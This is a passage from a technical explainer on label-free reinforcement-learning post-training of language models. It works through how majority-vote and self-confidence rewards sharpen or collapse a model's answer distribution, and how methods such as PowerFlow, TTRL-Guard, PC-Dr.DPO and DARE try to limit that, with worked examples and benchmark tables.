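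*Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a stationary distribution in the same way for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Its updates reward actions that are unlikely under the current model, whereas sharpening rewards likely ones. In the stationary distribution, the base distribution is therefore raised to a power between 0 and 1, which flattens it.

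### The same penalty with a majority vote

A majority-vote reward is never above 1, so it cannot outgrow the penalty. In a large group, the vote nearly always returns the leading answer, so responses with that answer earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The optimum multiplies the leading answer's odds against all other answers by e^(1/β). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for verified rewards.

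Suppose the leading answer has a probability of 0.60, which is odds of 1.5. With β = 1, the first round of training multiplies the odds by e, to 4.08, which is a probability of 0.80. In the next round the same answer wins, the reward is the same and the penalty is still measured from the base model, so the probability stays at 0.80. If the penalty were measured from the current model instead, the probability would rise to 0.92, then 0.97, and continue towards 1.

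The vote reward has no threshold at β = 1 because, unlike the log-probability reward, it does not grow as the model sharpens. But the model still nearly collapses when the penalty is weak. If the leading answer starts at probability 0.60, it finishes at 0.97 with β = 1/3 and above 0.9999 with β = 0.1. Votes with fewer samples sharpen the model less. With two answers, β = 1 and three samples per vote, the leading answer settles at about 0.75.

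A base penalty doesn't always restore the original leader if chance puts another answer ahead during training. If a runner-up that started at 0.40 takes the lead, its odds against the former leader settle at 0.67 × 2.72, a probability of 0.64, so it keeps winning the votes and stays ahead. With two answers and β = 1, training can settle with either answer ahead if that answer started above 0.27.

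Stopping early leaves the model less accurate than full collapse would. Suppose the model is well calibrated, so that a leading answer with probability 0.60 is right on 60% of such questions. A single sample is then right 52% of the time before training, 56% when the leading answer settles at 0.80, and 60% after full collapse. But stopping early lets the model keep producing the other answer. At a probability of 0.20, that answer appears at least once in four samples 59% of the time, and updates from other questions can still raise its probability.

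This assumes that the network can represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it can't and the reward is 0 or 1. The ideal solution keeps all rewarded responses in their original proportions. A network that can't represent this solution has to trade its share of rewarded responses against its distance from the base model, and a small β gives the distance little weight. At β = 0.01, a gain of five percentage points in that share outweighs the penalty for replacing 100 equally likely wordings with one. The trained model can therefore lose the variety that the penalty is meant to preserve.

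Matrenok and colleagues also vary the penalty by question. They replace the average reward with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses earns the reward, and show that this equals ordinary training with an effective penalty of

β / ( k · (1 − p)^(k−1) ),

where p is the success rate at the optimum. With k = 4 and β = 1, a response type that starts at 0.60 ends at 0.64 instead of 0.80, while one that starts at 0.05 ends at 0.24 instead of 0.13. Their experiments use verified rewards, for which success means being correct. If a developer used a vote instead, success would mean agreeing with the majority, and the method would only slow the sharpening of confident answers.

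### Training towards a fixed power distribution

PowerFlow, the method of Chen and colleagues, dispenses with rounds of reward. Its target is the base model's power distribution with an exponent α that the developer chooses, and the target stays the same throughout training. The method adapts generative flow networks, which learn to produce outputs in proportion to a given score. For each sampled response y to a question q, training reduces the squared value of

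log Z(q) + log π(y) − α · log π_base(y),

where Z(q) is a learned estimate of the rescaling constant. If this is zero for every response, the model equals the power distribution, and further training has nothing to correct.

Used directly, this loss causes the length collapse described earlier. Suppose that two responses both average −0.3 per token in log-probability, one with 100 tokens and the other with 300. At α = 4, the target makes the short one e^240 times as likely. Chen and colleagues therefore replace Z(q) with a constant raised to the power of the response's length and divide the whole expression by that length. The model then converges to

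π_base(y)^α · exp(−λ · length), rescaled,

where λ is the logarithm of the learned constant. A λ of −1.2 would make the two responses equally likely.

The correction moves the target away from the exact power distribution, but Chen and colleagues prove that the new target is the closest to it, in KL divergence, among distributions with the same average length. Responses of equal length keep their order, but responses of different lengths may swap places. In a trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about 9% of the pairs they checked were in a different order from the exact target.

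They trained on 18,000 mathematics questions without answers. They used α = 4 for base models and α = 2 for instruction-tuned models, which earlier training had already sharpened. The table shows single-response accuracy averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Low temperature | PowerFlow | GRPO with verified rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.9 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.9 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 32.8 |
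| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.9 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

Accuracy on MATH kept rising during training and response length stayed stable. On the largest model, majority-vote training reached 41.2, one point below PowerFlow.

Much of PowerFlow's gain probably comes from formatting. PowerFlow also penalises responses without a final answer in the required box. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with this penalty but no sharpening (α = 1), its average score rose from 20.9 to 29.9, two thirds of PowerFlow's gain on that model. They also used other groups' published models for the unsupervised baselines instead of retraining them, so small differences between methods mean little.

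The best exponent depends on the question. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) relates the effect of a larger exponent to the gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect responses, and measuring that gap requires labels. When the most probable response is wrong, accuracy can peak at an exponent near 2 and then fall, so α = 4 may be too high.

Consider a question with two possible responses, in which the correct one starts at 0.30.

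| Training | Final share of the correct response | Chance that it appears in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.997 |
| Current log-probability, base penalty, β = 2 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Majority vote, base penalty, β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Fixed power distribution, α = 4 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Collapse | 0 | 0 |

When the correct answer is in the minority, every form of training lowers its share, and a vote over the trained model's samples would still return the wrong answer. Stopping before collapse preserves the correct answer but doesn't change the order of the answers.

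### Watching for changes in the vote

Lin and colleagues intervene while the votes are unsettled. Their method, TTRL-Guard, records for each question the share of the last five steps in which the majority answer changed. It uses this flip rate in three ways:

- A question whose majority keeps changing gets less weight in the update. The weight falls further if the current majority looks strong despite recent changes. A question on which one answer has always dominated also loses a little weight, in case that answer is wrong.
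- While the flip rate is above 0.3, any other answer with at least 8 votes earns a small reward.
- Once a contested question has settled, training skips it 70% of the time, up to a quarter of all questions per step.

None of these rules depends on whether an answer is correct. A once-contested question is skipped as often when the model has settled on the right answer as when it has settled on the wrong one, and a wrong minority answer earns the same small reward as a correct one. Lin and colleagues found that giving minority answers more than the default weight lowered accuracy, which they attribute to wrong minority answers.

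Compared with ordinary majority-vote training, average single-response accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The table shows what happened to the MATH-500 problems, in percentages.

| | Llama, majority vote | Llama, TTRL-Guard | Qwen2.5-7B, majority vote | Qwen2.5-7B, TTRL-Guard |
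|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.1 | 57.3 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Problems that got worse | 60.2 | 28.0 | 15.8 | 5.4 |
| Stably right | 2.8 | 32.0 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Newly learned | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Wrong throughout | 36.4 | 35.2 | 20.2 | 22.0 |

The 60.2% includes the 53.8% of problems that Lin and colleagues classify as degraded, plus problems with smaller declines. As before, these shares are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. For Llama, the share of stably right problems rose by 29 points, but accuracy rose by only 5. The direction of the change is plausible, since the method protects problems that the model could already solve some of the time.

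The last row is more relevant when the majority answer is wrong. It counts problems that the model answered correctly in fewer than 15% of samples at the start and fewer than 50% at the end, and TTRL-Guard barely changed that count. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when the model starts out right on about 30–70% of samples, and that it has little to protect when correct answers are almost absent. TTRL-Guard's default thresholds are also the ones that scored best for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, so some of the gain there may come from tuning on the test problems.

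### Giving unreliable votes less influence

Wang and colleagues separated a vote's sampling error from the error that occurs when the population majority is wrong. They designed a method called PC-Dr.DPO to limit the damage from close votes. It draws 32 responses per question and pairs responses that match the winning answer with responses that don't. Training then raises the odds of the matching response in each pair.

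The size of the majority affects how the method weights the pairs. Each pair's weight is proportional to ν^(1/τ), where ν is the probability that the current model favours the pair's winner and τ is a constant multiplied by the winning answer's share of the votes. Each pair's update is proportional to 1 − ν, so a pair that the model already orders correctly produces a small update. For two pairs with ν = 0.8 and ν = 0.4, a τ of 1 gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33 and an average update factor of 0.33. Halving τ, as happens when the vote share is half as large, changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 and lowers the average factor to 0.28. Close votes therefore still train the model in the same direction, but with slightly smaller updates.

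The method also scores each answer by how much the previous update raised the probability of its responses, rather than by counting votes, so a minority answer can win. When all 32 responses to a question agree, the method stores them, and if a different answer later wins, it trains on the stored responses instead. This prevents the model from forgetting settled answers, including wrong ones. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, removing the stored responses lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.3%.

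Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matches or beats the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, counting 18 wins, 4 ties and 2 cases in which every method collapsed. Many wins were small, such as 80.3% against 79.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. The largest wins came where other methods broke down. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, majority-vote training lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%.

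Some of the ties may be failures too. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, three methods, including PC-Dr.DPO, left Qwen2.5-3B at exactly 28.8%, below the untrained model's 29.6%. PC-Dr.DPO also left the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 28.8%. All four trained models could have scored the same because they chose one letter for every question.

The penalty in this method is measured against the previous round's model, and Lin and colleagues set their penalty to zero. Neither method therefore has the fixed anchor that lets the exact updates stop before collapse, so both mainly delay it.

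### Can confidence pick out the correct answer?

Du and colleagues try to identify correct minority answers by how sure the model was when it wrote them. Their method, DARE, measures an answer's uncertainty as the average entropy of the next-token probabilities in the responses that lead to it. It divides each answer's vote count by its uncertainty and rescales the results into shares. Each response's reward is its answer's share plus a bonus proportional to

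(1 − fraction of votes) × (1 − uncertainty),

which favours answers that are rare but confident. Very rare answers get nothing.

Suppose that six of ten samples give a wrong answer with uncertainty 0.5 and four give the correct answer with uncertainty 0.25. The adjusted shares are 0.43 for the wrong answer and 0.57 for the correct one, so the correct answer gets a higher reward even without the bonus. If the uncertainties are swapped, the wrong answer's share rises to 0.75, and it gets a higher reward than its vote count alone would give it. If the uncertainties are equal, the more common answer always gets the higher reward.

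Averaged over five benchmarks, DARE scored 2.6 points higher than majority-vote training for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (42.2% against 39.6%) and 2.0 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B (48.6% against 46.6%). The paper's printed averages are about two points higher for both methods, but the gaps are the same. Du and colleagues say that many correct minority responses have low uncertainty, but an accuracy gain on a whole benchmark doesn't show that these responses have lower uncertainty than the wrong majority responses to the same question.

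DARE and the scoring in PC-Dr.DPO can both move a model towards a minority answer for reasons other than its frequency. But both signals come from the model itself, so neither shows whether that answer is correct. If a model confidently gives the same wrong answer in 90% of samples, DARE assigns a smaller reward to a correct answer that the model reaches hesitantly.
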